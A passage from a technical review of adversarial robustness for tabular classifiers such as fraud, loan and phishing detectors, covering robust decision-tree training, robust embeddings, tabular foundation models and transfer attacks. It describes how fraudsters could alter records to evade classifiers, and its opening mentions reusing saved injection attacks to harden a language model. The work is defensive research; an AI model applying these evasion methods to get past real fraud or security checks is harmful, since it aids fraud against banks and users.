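The compute-heavy search may also be needed only once. Chen and colleagues saved the injections from this run and used them to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, in 56 GPU-hours with no new attacks. This cut the genetic attack's success rate from 93.7% to 13.3%. In *MixAT*, by contrast, attacks prepared in advance roughly doubled the share of requests on which the model failed under any attack, from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3-8B. The saved injections may have remained useful because they came from a search against a model that was becoming steadily harder to fool, whereas the attacks in *MixAT* targeted the undefended model. If the same holds for tables, a bank could use graph search in one training run and reuse the altered payments to train later models.

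## Training robust decision trees directly

Most of the training methods above follow a gradient, but a tree ensemble doesn't have one because its output changes only when a value crosses a threshold. Instead, an algorithm builds each tree from the top down, trying every feature and threshold at each node and keeping the split that best separates the classes. A defender can therefore add attacked records to the training data or change how the algorithm scores splits.

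### Adding attacked records at each boosting round

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* added attacked examples during gradient boosting of a classifier that told handwritten 2s from 6s. Before fitting each new tree, a greedy search changed up to 28 of the 784 pixels in every training image to make the current ensemble as wrong as possible. The new tree was trained on both the original and altered images. The search is fast because it goes through each tree once, working out which single-pixel change would lead to each leaf.

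The model trained on more than 11 million altered images in 1,000 rounds. Its test error fell from 0.25% to 0.20%, though it needed deeper trees. Of the eight models tested, it became the hardest to fool by changing a few pixels. But it was easier to fool than the undefended ensemble when attacks made small changes to many pixels.

*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) suggests that the early trees in a boosted ensemble remain weak points because they were grown before the model had seen many attacks, and boosting never revises a finished tree. A neural network, by contrast, updates all its weights on every new attack.

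A simpler version is to attack the finished model once and retrain it with the altered examples added to the training set. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tested this on a cybersecurity classifier built with XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosting library. The attack was a random search that needs only the model's scores, and the altered examples enlarged the training set by 25%. Clean accuracy fell by 0.001, but the retrained model was still easy to fool. Under the same kind of attack, its accuracy was 32% at a budget of 0.167 and 7% at the full budget of 0.3.

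### Scoring a split by its worst case

Chen and colleagues build the attack into the choice of split. For feature $j$ and threshold $\eta$, let $S$ be the usual score, where higher is better. If an attacker can move every feature by up to $\varepsilon$, the algorithm chooses

$$(j^*,\eta^*)=\arg\max_{j,\eta}\;\min_{|x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon}\;S(j,\eta;\,x'_1,\dots,x'_n).$$

Only records within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold can cross it. The made-up payments below have two features, scaled from 0 to 1, and the attacker can move each value by up to $\varepsilon = 0.10$. Both candidate splits have a threshold of 0.50, and an asterisk marks each value that can cross it.

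| Payment | Class | Account age | Past orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fraud | 0.30 | 0.45* |
| 2 | Fraud | 0.42* | 0.10 |
| 3 | Fraud | 0.44* | 0.25 |
| 4 | Fraud | 0.45* | 0.20 |
| 5 | Fraud | 0.47* | 0.65 |
| 6 | Honest | 0.54* | 0.30 |
| 7 | Honest | 0.55* | 0.80 |
| 8 | Honest | 0.56* | 0.75 |
| 9 | Honest | 0.58* | 0.90 |
| 10 | Honest | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A common score is based on Gini impurity, the chance that two random draws from the same side of the split belong to different classes. It is 0.50 before the split, and a good split lowers it.

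| Split | Ordinary impurity | Worst-case impurity |
|---|---|---|
| Account age at 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Past orders at 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

Ordinary training splits on account age, which separates the classes perfectly. But if two frauds move up and three honest payments move down, both sides are half fraud and the split gives no information. Only payment 1 can cross the split on past orders, so that split remains partly informative and robust training picks it.

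Eight payments can cross the account-age threshold, which gives $2^8=256$ arrangements, and each further record that can cross doubles the number. For XGBoost, Chen and colleagues therefore check only four arrangements: the records that can cross all stay where they are, all end up on the left, all end up on the right, or all swap sides. In the example, this shortcut puts the worst-case impurity of account age at 0.44 instead of 0.50, which is still high enough to reject the split.

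*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* instead uses a greedy search, which takes the movable records one at a time and puts each on whichever side makes the split worse. Going down the table in order, the search reaches the true worst case of 0.50. On four benchmark datasets, it found a more harmful arrangement than the four-case shortcut did for 88 to 99.7% of the splits tested.

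To measure robustness, Chen and colleagues used an exact attack from *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*. It turns the ensemble into a mixed-integer linear program, with variables for the answer to each question and for the active leaf in each tree. A solver finds the nearest input that fools the model. On the 2s and 6s, the average distance to that input rose from 0.064 to 0.315, while clean accuracy went from 99.8% to 99.7%. On cod-rna, a dataset of RNA sequences, the distance rose only from 0.034 to 0.054, and accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%. Chen and colleagues had trained that model against changes of 0.2, far more than it could resist, so training against smaller changes might have reduced accuracy less.

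### Training on an upper bound

A split that is robust at one node doesn't guarantee that the whole ensemble is robust. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, train on a bound that covers the ensemble. Let $y$ be 1 or −1 for the correct class, so that the model is right when $y\sum_t f_t(x)$ is positive, where $f_t$ is the output of tree $t$. Then

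$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_t y f_t(x+\delta)\;\ge\;\sum_t\;\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y f_t(x+\delta).$$

The right-hand side is easy to compute by finding the worst leaf that the altered record could reach in each tree and adding up the values of those leaves. If the total is positive, no permitted change can make the model misclassify the record.

The bound can be too pessimistic because it lets the attacker make a different change for each tree. Suppose one tree's output drops from 3 to −1 if the attacker lowers the amount, and another tree's drops from 2 to −1 if the attacker raises it. The attacker can't do both, so the lowest total they can reach is 1 and the record is safe. The bound gives −2, so it can't certify the record.

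The algorithm fits each new tree to reduce the loss implied by this bound and prunes any branches that would raise it. For stumps, which are trees with a single question, Andriushchenko and Hein can compute the worst case exactly. They group the stumps by feature and find the worst value of each feature separately.

The next table compares boosted trees with at most four levels of questions. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy by exact verification, in percent. "Attacked examples" means that attacked examples were added to the training data at each boosting round.

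| Data and budget | Ordinary | Attacked examples | Worst-case splits | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 99.3, 19.0 | 100, 73.0 | 99.3, 86.9 | 99.3, 93.4 |
| Diabetes, 0.05 | 77.3, 44.8 | 73.4, 53.2 | 77.9, 59.7 | 72.7, 64.3 |
| cod-rna, 0.025 | 96.6, 58.4 | 89.1, 75.2 | 89.8, 75.8 | 93.1, 78.7 |
| Digits 2 and 6, 0.3 | 99.6, 10.4 | 97.7, 84.9 | 99.5, 93.1 | 99.3, 96.2 |

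(For ordinary trees on cod-rna, the paper's main table gives 62.4%, which its detailed results list as accuracy under a weaker attack.)

The upper bound gave the highest robust accuracy on all eight two-class datasets in the paper, including these four. On the diabetes dataset, however, a model that always predicted "no diabetes" would do about as well under attack, because about 65% of the people in it don't have diabetes.

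Andriushchenko and Hein also plotted the models' split thresholds for the digits. Most pixels are fully black or fully white, and the robust model's thresholds were nearly always between 0.3 and 0.7, where a change of 0.3 can't move those pixels across the threshold. The ordinary model and the one trained on attacked examples often had thresholds close to 0 or 1.

### Which methods give a proof

Of these methods, only training on the upper bound also provides a proof of robustness. On the four datasets above, the robust accuracy certified by the bound was at most 0.3 percentage points below the exact value. Computing the bound took 3.5 seconds for the cod-rna test set, while the exact solver took 32 minutes. For a ten-class digit model, the times were 4.6 seconds and 5.5 days.

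Adding attacked examples and scoring splits by their worst case provide no such guarantee. A defender can still prove that individual records are safe by running an exact solver on the finished model, but the problem is NP-hard and the solver may not finish. The solver was still running after a day on the ensemble hardened in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) describes a quicker method, Veritas, which searches a graph of the ensemble but can also time out. If no solver finishes, the defender knows only that the model resisted the attacks that were tried.

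A robustness proof covers only the perturbation set it assumes. The budgets above limit each feature separately, but an attacker with a fixed sum of money must choose which changes to make. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) extends the upper bound to limits on the total change across features.

They show which budgets are hard to verify. In a single tree, every leaf corresponds to a box of inputs, so a verifier only has to measure the distance from the record to each box. For an ensemble of stumps, a limit on the number of changed features is also easy to verify. The verifier finds the largest drop in score that each feature can cause, then adds up the biggest drops, as many as the limit allows. But a limit on total distance turns the task into a knapsack problem, which makes it NP-complete. Wang and colleagues get a safe approximation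 by dividing the budget into small steps. If the price list is in whole cents, the same method could give an exact answer for stumps, since a $25 budget has only 2,500 steps.

Kireev and colleagues report that training against attacks with a limit on total distance usually worked about as well as training against attacks with a limit on each feature, and in a few cases worked better.

### Training time

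The 2019 papers on worst-case splits and the upper bound include little data on training time in seconds. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, timed both methods alongside GROOT, a newer way to score splits. GROOT finds the exact worst case for each split in constant time. It can do this for impurity scores because they depend only on how many records of each class fall on each side. In the ten-payment example, this reduces the 256 arrangements to 25 combinations of counts, and a formula can find the worst combination without trying each one.

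The table gives median results on up to 10,000 payments from IEEE-CIS, computed on one processor core. The times cover training one model and exclude the search for its settings.

| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 77 | 10 | 0.32 |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 76 | 3 | 2.20 |
| GROOT forest | 77 | 76 | 2.51 |
| Worst-case splits, forest | 76 | 73 | 2.20 |
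| Worst-case splits, boosted trees | 74 | 41 | 3.14 |
| Provably robust boosting | 78 | 78 | 2,823 |

GROOT trained in under three seconds, about eight times as long as an ordinary forest. That ratio is similar to the one for training on images against a ten-step attack. Provably robust boosting took 47 minutes. Its training time can grow with the square of the number of records, so in the worst case training on the full 590,000 payments would take nearly four months on one core.

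These gains are for extremely small changes. The budget was 0.000152, or $1.52 for an amount that ranges from $0 to $10,000. Gerlach and colleagues chose it so that attacks would succeed on about 10% of the records that an ordinary forest classifies correctly, but attacks succeeded on 87% of them for the ordinary forest in the table. The forests were tuned separately, which may explain some of the gap, but the result shouldn't be read as evidence about realistic fraud.

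Provably robust boosting had equal clean and robust accuracy, which also needs checking because the model could be giving every payment the same label. Gerlach and colleagues don't report how much fraud each model caught.

On some datasets robust training wasn't needed. For German credit applications, an ordinary forest tuned for both clean and robust accuracy reached 73% and 70% respectively, while GROOT reached 70% and 69%. GROOT forests also took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train, and a defender who tunes a model's settings for robustness has to verify every candidate.

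### Different limits for different features

*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* uses its separate limits on raising and lowering each feature when choosing splits. Feature $j$ can move within $[x_j-l_j,\;x_j+h_j]$, which determines which records can cross each threshold. The ranges can also depend on the record, so a defender can, for example, hold honest records fixed.

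The paper tested this on Twitter spam links. The evasion cost in the table is the average weighted change the exact attack needed. Features that are harder to change have higher weights. The cost-aware model allowed changes of 0.09 to the easiest features and 0.03 to the hardest.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | False alarms (%) | Evasion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
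| Equal limit of 0.03 | 96.6 | 5.5 | 0.070 |
| Equal limit of 0.05 | 94.5 | 7.3 | 0.109 |
| Equal limit of 0.10 | 91.9 | 12.0 | 0.133 |
| Cost-aware | 97.8 | 2.7 | 0.090 |

The cost-aware model beats the model with a limit of 0.03 on all three measures. However, cost-aware training is the more robust method, as the paper presents it, only when compared with the smallest equal limit. Models with larger equal limits were harder to evade than any of the 19 cost-aware models, but much less accurate. The benefit of cost-aware training is a better trade-off, because it increased evasion cost tenfold while lowering accuracy by 1.6 points. But it also tripled false alarms, which could matter more in a spam filter than the loss of accuracy.

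### Why one-hot columns break these methods

All of these methods were designed mainly for numerical features, and Andriushchenko and Hein explicitly limit theirs to continuous ones. As with neural networks, setting the same perturbation limit on every one-hot column either forbids every change of category or allows them all. For trees the cutoff is 0.5, because tree software usually puts the threshold on a one-hot column there. For example, if the columns stand for gmail.com, yahoo.com and earthlink.net, a payment with the values (1, 0, 0) can't switch from gmail.com under a limit below 0.5, but can switch to either of the other domains under a limit above it.

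If an attacker can change each column by at most 0.3, a one-hot email domain of (1, 0, 0) can move only as far as (0.7, 0.3, 0.3). No value crosses the tree's split threshold of 0.5, so training treats the email domain as fixed. The model may then rely on it even more, although a yahoo.com address costs only $0.12.

With a limit of 0.6, the attacker can reach (0.4, 0.6, 0.6), which the trees treat as both a yahoo.com address and an earthlink.net address. The attacker can also flip every other one-hot column in the record without exceeding the limit. Every record can therefore cross the threshold of a split on any of these columns, so the split's worst-case gain is zero and robust training never uses the column.

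Gerlach and colleagues avoid one-hot columns by numbering the categories, but this imposes an arbitrary order. In alphabetical order, gmail.com is halfway between earthlink.net and yahoo.com, so a switch between gmail.com and either of them has the same length, even though one switch costs $50 and the other $0.12.

Separate ranges for each direction solve part of the problem. A defender could let the yahoo.com column change in both directions but let the earthlink.net column change only from 1 to 0. An earthlink.net address would then remain a sign of honesty, because the attacker could not switch to one. But the attacker in training could still have two addresses at once, and nothing would limit total spending. During testing, the exact attack can at least rule out double addresses by requiring exactly one column in each group to be 1.

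Treant, a method by Calzavara and colleagues, comes closer to a real budget. Its attacker follows a list of rules, each of which uses up a set amount of a fixed budget. But the algorithm has to work out which combinations of rules fit within that budget, and Gerlach and colleagues found that it took 48 minutes on a dataset of 351 records and couldn't finish on IEEE-CIS within two days. Kireev and colleagues judged in 2023 that no existing algorithm could train trees against their attacker, whose budget is in money, so they train embeddings in a neural network and transfer those to the trees.

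## Transferring robustness to tree ensembles and pretrained tabular models

A defender can transfer robustness to a tree ensemble, which has no gradients, by running gradient-based adversarial training on a neural network and reusing part of that network in the ensemble. Attacks can also transfer between models. An attacker who can't compute gradients for a bank's trees can train a substitute network, called a surrogate, alter a payment until the surrogate accepts it, and then submit that payment to the bank. Attacks transfer when the two models rely on similar evidence, whereas robustness transfers only if the ensemble reuses part of the hardened network.

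Mathov and colleagues showed early on that records altered to fool a neural surrogate can also fool tree models. On three datasets, 94 to 99.8% of their altered records fooled the surrogate, and 14 to 38% of those records also fooled gradient-boosted trees, random forests or single decision trees. That share rose to 30–61% when the attack chose which features to change by their importance to the target model instead of by the surrogate's gradients.

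### Training only the first layer against attacks

To transfer robustness to trees, Kireev and colleagues use what they call universal robust embeddings. The first layer of their network is the embedding matrix $Q$. Trees can read embeddings too, so a defender can replace every category in the table with its embedding and train any tree model on the result. The trees never see the later layers, whose weights are $\theta$, so any robustness that the network has learned there is lost. The embeddings therefore have to do all the defensive work:

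$$\min_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\tilde x'} L\big(f_{\theta^*(Q)}(Q\tilde x'),\,y\big)\Big],\qquad \theta^*(Q)=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[L\big(f_\theta(Q\bar x),\,y\big)\big].$$

Here $\bar x$ is the unaltered record and $\tilde x'$ ranges over the blends of categories that the attacker can afford. The second formula says that the later layers always learn from clean data. In practice, the method has four steps:

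1. Hold $Q$ fixed and make several ordinary updates to $\theta$ on clean records.
2. Hold $\theta$ fixed, attack each batch with Cat-PGD, and update only $Q$ to lower the loss on the attacked records. Then return to step 1, and repeat for a set number of rounds.
3. Merge embeddings that lie close together.
4. Train an ordinary forest or boosted ensemble on the merged embeddings.

Alternating the first two steps favors embeddings that hide differences an attacker could exploit. Suppose gmail.com addresses are slightly more common in fraud than yahoo.com addresses. If $Q$ keeps the two domains apart, the later layers will use the difference, because they are never trained on attacks, and the next attack will exploit it. $Q$ can prevent this by moving the two embeddings together. Moving earthlink.net would bring no such benefit, because that domain is outside the attacker's budget.

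Passing on the last layer's output instead would lose information. In a test with an ordinarily trained network, the gradient-boosting library LightGBM scored 81.2% on the original IEEE-CIS payment data, 81.0% on first-layer embeddings and 78.9% on last-layer embeddings. A random forest's score fell by 0.6 points with first-layer embeddings and by 4.8 points with last-layer embeddings.

### Why close embeddings have to merge

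Without the third step, the transfer barely works. Suppose, for simplicity, that training gives each domain a single number, with gmail.com at 0.50, yahoo.com at 0.52 and earthlink.net at 1.40. A smooth network gives nearly the same answer at 0.50 and 0.52. A tree can put a threshold at 0.51 and give the two domains arbitrarily different outputs, because its splits depend only on the order of the values.

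The merging algorithm measures the distance between every pair of a feature's embeddings, sets a threshold at a chosen percentile of these distances, and groups embeddings that are no further apart than the threshold. It then replaces each embedding with its group's average. In the example, gmail.com and yahoo.com both become 0.51, so switching between them cannot change any tree's output.

Kireev and colleagues tested this with boosted stumps on BAF, a dataset of bank account applications. Ordinary stumps had 74.1% clean and 46.8% robust accuracy. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent. A higher merging setting merges more categories.

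| Embeddings | No merging | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating training | 74.9, 48.3 | 74.1, 51.9 | 71.9, 61.4 | 71.6, 70.9 | 68.1, 67.7 |
| Adversarial training of the whole network | 74.3, 48.3 | 72.4, 51.0 | 71.8, 55.1 | 70.8, 53.3 | 70.8, 53.4 |
| Random | 74.5, 49.1 | 71.7, 44.7 | 71.7, 44.7 | 71.7, 44.7 | 68.8, 47.3 |

Unmerged robust embeddings do no better than random ones. Alternating training beats adversarial training of the whole network by a wide margin, which supports building the defence into the first layer. The main results for these stumps match the 0.20 setting, but 0.15 is more than three points better on both measures, so a defender should try several settings on held-out data.

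### Accuracy and training time

The next table compares ordinary trees with trees trained on robust embeddings. The attack is a graph search over real records, with a budget of $10 on IEEE-CIS, $1 on BAF and $100 on Credit (simulated card purchases). Cells show clean and robust accuracy in percent.

| Model | IEEE-CIS | BAF | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 83.6, 48.0 | 72.3, 42.8 | 78.0, 55.2 |
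| – with robust embeddings | 81.0, 81.0 | 65.8, 65.8 | 73.4, 66.7 |
| LightGBM | 81.2, 53.9 | 74.1, 49.2 | 83.1, 69.9 |
| – with robust embeddings | 79.3, 78.5 | 68.1, 67.5 | 79.6, 72.5 |
| Boosted stumps | 66.9, 44.7 | 74.1, 46.8 | 82.1, 70.9 |
| – with robust embeddings | 66.3, 66.3 | 68.1, 67.7 | 80.6, 71.4 |
| CatBoost | 76.5, 51.1 | 74.4, 48.2 | 83.3, 71.7 |
| – with robust embeddings | 76.1, 72.0 | 67.2, 67.2 | 79.7, 71.9 |

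The trade-off is very good on IEEE-CIS, where LightGBM gains 24.6 points of robust accuracy and loses 1.9 points of clean accuracy. Both LightGBM and the random forest beat the network that Kireev and colleagues trained with Cat-PGD (74.9% clean, 72.6% robust). On BAF, the trees gain 18 to 23 points of robust accuracy but lose 6 to 7 points of clean accuracy. On Credit, only the random forest gains much robust accuracy. CatBoost, another boosting library, gains 0.2 points there and loses 3.6 points of clean accuracy, so a bank would do better not to use the transfer with it.

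Better embeddings can reduce the loss. On BAF, LightGBM reached 71.4% for both clean and robust accuracy with embeddings from FT-Transformer, a newer network for tables. That is about three points above its clean accuracy with TabNet embeddings. For a neural network, however, training the whole network directly is usually better. On IEEE-CIS, an ordinary TabNet given robust embeddings reached 69.0% clean and 61.9% robust accuracy, well below Cat-PGD on both.

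Several models in the table have identical clean and robust accuracy. Merging can explain this. If every change the attacker can make stays within a merged group, the trees receive the same input before and after the attack. Elsewhere, identical accuracies have been a sign that a model gives every record the same label, but that explanation fits less well here because such a model would score 50% on these balanced datasets.

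Kireev and colleagues also compare their stumps with stumps trained by Wang and colleagues' method for limits on total distance. Those stumps reached 52.4% clean and 11.1% robust accuracy on IEEE-CIS. The attack changes only the fraudulent half of the data, so 11.1% robust accuracy means the model classified at most 22% of honest payments correctly. It flagged most payments as fraud, so outperforming it is weak evidence that Kireev and colleagues' method works well.

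The same comparison supplies the training times, in minutes:

| Dataset | Robust embeddings and stumps together | Wang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 9.6 | 233 |
| BAF | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Credit | 3.3 | 175 |

The new method is about 24 times as fast on IEEE-CIS and 53 times as fast on Credit, but on BAF it saves less than two minutes. Some robust tree methods are much faster than the one in this comparison. GROOT, for example, trained a forest on up to 10,000 payments in under three seconds. The better reasons to use embeddings are that they account for the cost of changing each feature, which GROOT doesn't, and that a defender can reuse them to train another set of stumps in seconds.

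### Deleting or grouping the features instead

A forest trained without the mutable features would also have equal clean and robust accuracy. Mathov and colleagues had already named this as the obvious baseline in 2020, but Kireev and colleagues don't include it, so their results don't show how much of the benefit comes from the embeddings and how much from relying less on those features.

On IEEE-CIS, removing the mutable features lowered accuracy by 7.0 points in the 2022 paper by Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso. If LightGBM lost the same amount, it would score about 74%, with or without an attack. Deleting those features would then account for about 20 of the 24.6 points of robust accuracy that the embeddings add, and training a network first would account for the other four or so. This rough estimate could easily be off by several points because the two papers' set-ups differ, but running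 the actual test would take minutes.

Grouping categories by price might close the rest of the gap without any network. Against a fraudster with a $10 budget on IEEE-CIS, a defender could drop the device type, put all email domains that cost less than $10 into one group, and leave the expensive domains and the card brands as they are. The fraudster could still move from an expensive domain to a cheap one, but that helps only if the model gives cheap domains a lower fraud score.

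The random embeddings in the merging experiment partly test this idea. They show that grouping arbitrary categories doesn't help, but not whether grouping categories by the price of switching between them would. On Credit it probably wouldn't. A fraudster can travel 1,000 kilometres for $100, so affordable switches link each city to its neighbours, those cities to their own neighbours, and so on. If every switch a fraudster can afford has to stay within a group, nearly all the cities end up in the same one, which amounts to deleting the feature. This chain of cities may also be one reason learned embeddings gain so little on Credit.

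### Models that learn from labelled rows

A tabular foundation model is a transformer pretrained on a huge number of synthetic tables. To use one, a bank supplies a set of labelled rows, called the context, and the new rows to classify. The model predicts the labels of the new rows without training on the bank's data. TabPFNv2, the best-known example, accepts up to 10,000 context rows with up to 500 features. TabICL is designed for larger tables.

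*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined how these models use the context. TabPFNv2 behaves much like a weighted vote. In its ninth layer, each new row puts most of its attention on a few context rows, whose labels largely determine its predicted class. When the researchers forced that layer to attend equally to all rows, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, no better than always guessing the most common class. TabICLv2 instead behaves as if it averaged the context rows of each class and picked the class with the nearest average.

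Without a defence, pretrained tabular models are about as easy to fool as boosted trees. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* attacked them with CAA, which combines gradient and genetic attacks and obeys the rules linking columns. On the Lending Club loans, the attack reduced the share of bad loans caught by TabPFNv2 from 59.7% to 9.0%, and by XGBoost from 67.9% to 10.3%.

### Changing the weights or changing the context

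A conventional network can be made robust only through its weights, but a tabular foundation model also has a context, and the same paper tries both. Adversarial fine-tuning splits the labelled rows into parts. It uses all but one part as the context and attacks the rows in the remaining part to raise the model's loss. It then updates the weights to lower that loss, moves on to the next part, and reshuffles the split after each pass. At test time, the model uses the new weights with the original context.

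Adversarial in-context learning uses the same rotation but never touches the weights. Each altered row goes back into the context with its correct label, replacing the original. The next attack therefore faces a context that already contains altered rows. Each attack starts again from the original version of a row, so repeated passes don't push it further and further away. The stated goal is

$$\min_{\delta^*}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\;L\big(h_\theta(x+\delta\mid X+\delta^*,\,Y),\,y\big)\Big],$$

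where $X$ and $Y$ are the context rows and their labels, $\delta$ is the attacker's change to a new row and $\delta^*$ is the defender's change to the context.

The voting picture suggests why this could work. An attacker alters a bad loan until its nearest neighbours in the context are good loans, which outvote the rest. If the context already contains bad loans altered in the same way, some of them will be among the nearest neighbours and vote "bad".

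However, the algorithm doesn't search for the best $\delta^*$. It inserts rows that fooled the model and relies on them to help. The paper proves that the procedure converges, but the proof assumes that each replacement, on average, lowers the loss on attacked held-out rows. Evidence that the defence works therefore has to come from experiments.

In those experiments, the defender's attack had a distance limit of 0.3 and the final attack had a limit of 0.5. The table gives the percentage of bad loans, phishing addresses and intensive-care deaths that each model still caught under CAA.

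| Model and defence | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, no defence | 9.0 | 25.2 | 30.8 |
| – fine-tuned against CAA | 12.0 | 31.2 | 31.1 |
| – context altered by CAPGD | 14.7 | 25.9 | 42.5 |
| – context altered by CAA | 41.2 | 69.4 | 51.5 |
| TabICL, no defence | 10.2 | 20.2 | 30.5 |
| – fine-tuned against CAA | 20.4 | 22.6 | 32.2 |
| – context altered by CAPGD | 20.8 | 31.0 | 50.3 |
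| – context altered by CAA | 39.6 | 75.6 | 54.7 |

Altering the context with CAA helps in every case, while fine-tuning does little. The paper attributes this to the models depending more on their context than on their weights for new tasks. Its introduction gives the gain on loans as 9.9% to 41.2%, but the first figure is TabICL's starting point in one table and the second is TabPFNv2's result.

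Fine-tuning may also have changed the weights too little. The learning rate started at one millionth, and five parts and 20 passes would give only 100 updates, enough to move each weight by roughly 0.0001. Changes this small can still matter. Fine-tuning TabICL against CAPGD, the gradient half of CAA, lowered the share of intensive-care deaths it identified without an attack from 75.5% to 54.6%. But nobody has shown that a longer or better-tuned run would fail.

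CAPGD alone is a poor choice for building the context. On phishing addresses, TabPFNv2 with a CAPGD context caught 94.7% of the addresses altered by CAPGD but only 25.9% of those altered by CAA, almost the same as with no defence. Contexts built with CAA could be similarly weak against stronger attacks. Extending the genetic search from 50 to 200 generations more than halved the share of altered phishing addresses that the undefended models caught, and the paper tests its altered contexts only at 100 generations.

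### How the altered context compares with a hardened network

As in TabularBench, a model could catch a larger share of the attacked class just by flagging more records. The false-alarm rate can be calculated from the paper's clean-data results, using overall accuracy, the share caught and the class sizes. CAA contexts raised it by at most two and a half points on the three datasets, so the gains are real, though they differ greatly in value.

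Under attack, TabICL catches 75.6% of phishing addresses and wrongly flags about 6% of legitimate ones. TabularBench's adversarially trained STG catches 90.0% but wrongly flags 22%, so many users would prefer TabICL. On loans, TabPFNv2 catches 41.2% of bad loans under attack and flags 31% of good ones, so the attack removes most of its ability to tell them apart. On HELOC, a dataset of home-equity borrowers, altering TabPFNv2's context raised the share of bad borrowers it catches under attack from 0.3% to 35.4%, but it also flags about 33% of good borrowers, which is hardly better than flagging people at random.

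The paper's introduction reports that STG, a conventional network, reaches 81.5% on the loan data after adversarial training. However, its results table lists STG at 13.4%, close to the 12.1% in TabularBench. The table's highest figure is 69.9%, for TabTransformer, which is still well above 41.2%. TabularBench's version of TabTransformer flags 45% of good loans, but even allowing for that, it separates attacked bad loans from good ones better than TabPFNv2 does.

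Hardening also makes a model that needs no training less convenient to use. With CAPGD as the attack, altering TabPFNv2's context took about two hours on the loan data and 5.6 hours on the intensive-care data, almost exactly as long as fine-tuning. Using CAA probably takes longer, since its genetic search accounts for more than 90% of its attack time on these models.

### Attacks that cross between model families

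*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* also replayed each model's altered records on the other models. The table shows the percentage of bad loans that undefended models caught. Each row names the model used to craft the attack.

| Attack crafted on | Random forest | XGBoost | TabPFNv2 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.6 | 67.9 | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| Random forest | 27.5 | 42.1 | 34.6 | 35.8 |
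| XGBoost | 39.2 | 10.3 | 28.8 | 29.7 |
| TabPFNv2 | 30.8 | 32.7 | 9.2 | 22.7 |
| TabICL | 34.8 | 36.8 | 26.0 | 10.1 |
| VIME | 6.5 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 8.8 |

Attacks transfer in both directions between trees and foundation models. TabPFNv2 is a convenient surrogate because an attacker needs only some labelled loans and doesn't have to train it. Attacks crafted on TabPFNv2 are more effective against XGBoost than attacks crafted on a random forest.

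VIME, an ordinary neural network, is a far better surrogate on this dataset. Attacks crafted on it leave the random forest catching 6.5% of bad loans, compared with 27.5% under the direct attack on the forest. A direct attack that searched well enough would do at least as much damage as a transferred one, so the direct figure overstates the forest's robustness by at least 21 points. CAA can't use its gradient-based half on trees, so only its genetic search remains. Tests of tree ensembles should therefore also include records crafted on a few neural networks, which takes little extra work. The same applies to tests of altered contexts, for which the paper uses only direct attacks.

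The pattern varies between datasets. On phishing addresses, VIME's attacks left XGBoost catching 72.9%, far above the 16.3% under direct attack.

Keeping the context secret gives some protection. When the attacker's copy of TabPFNv2 used different loans from the same source as context, the bank's copy caught 32.6% of the altered loans, compared with 9.2% when both copies used the same context. On the intensive-care data, secrecy raised the rate by less than five percentage points.

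In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to imitate each target model's predicted probabilities, ran 50 PGD steps against that network and tested the altered records on TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost. As a control, which most such tests lack, they also added random noise of the same maximum size to the same original records. On CIC-IDS2017, a network traffic dataset, the attack changed predictions for a larger share of records than noise did, by up to 38 percentage points for TabPFN-2.5 and up to 38.5 for XGBoost.

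The attack fooled TabICL 35 points more often than noise alone did at the smallest budget, but less than one point more often at the largest. At the largest budget, a high success rate therefore mainly measures how fragile the model is to any disturbance. Nassiri and colleagues let the attack change every feature and ignored the rules linking features, so many of the altered records may not represent traffic that anyone could send.

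### Adversarial pretraining

Both defences for foundation models need a new round of attacks for each dataset. A developer could instead run adversarial training once, during pretraining, and release a model that is robust on any table. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves that this can work in a simplified setting.

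Each task in the proof has two classes whose records form bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance $\Sigma$, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. (Tasks differ by a random rotation, which the context reveals.) The best ordinary classifier weights the features by $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. If an attacker can move a record by a limited straight-line distance, the best weights become

$$(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,$$

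where $\tau$ grows with the attacker's budget. Adding $\tau$ reduces the weight on features that are informative only because they vary so little. Suppose $\mu=(2,\,0.3)$ and the two features have variances of 1 and 0.01. The ordinary weights are 2 and 30, so the second feature supplies more than two thirds of a typical record's score (9 out of 13), although an attacker can reverse it with a small change. With a budget of 1.04, $\tau$ is 1 and the weights become 1 and 0.30.

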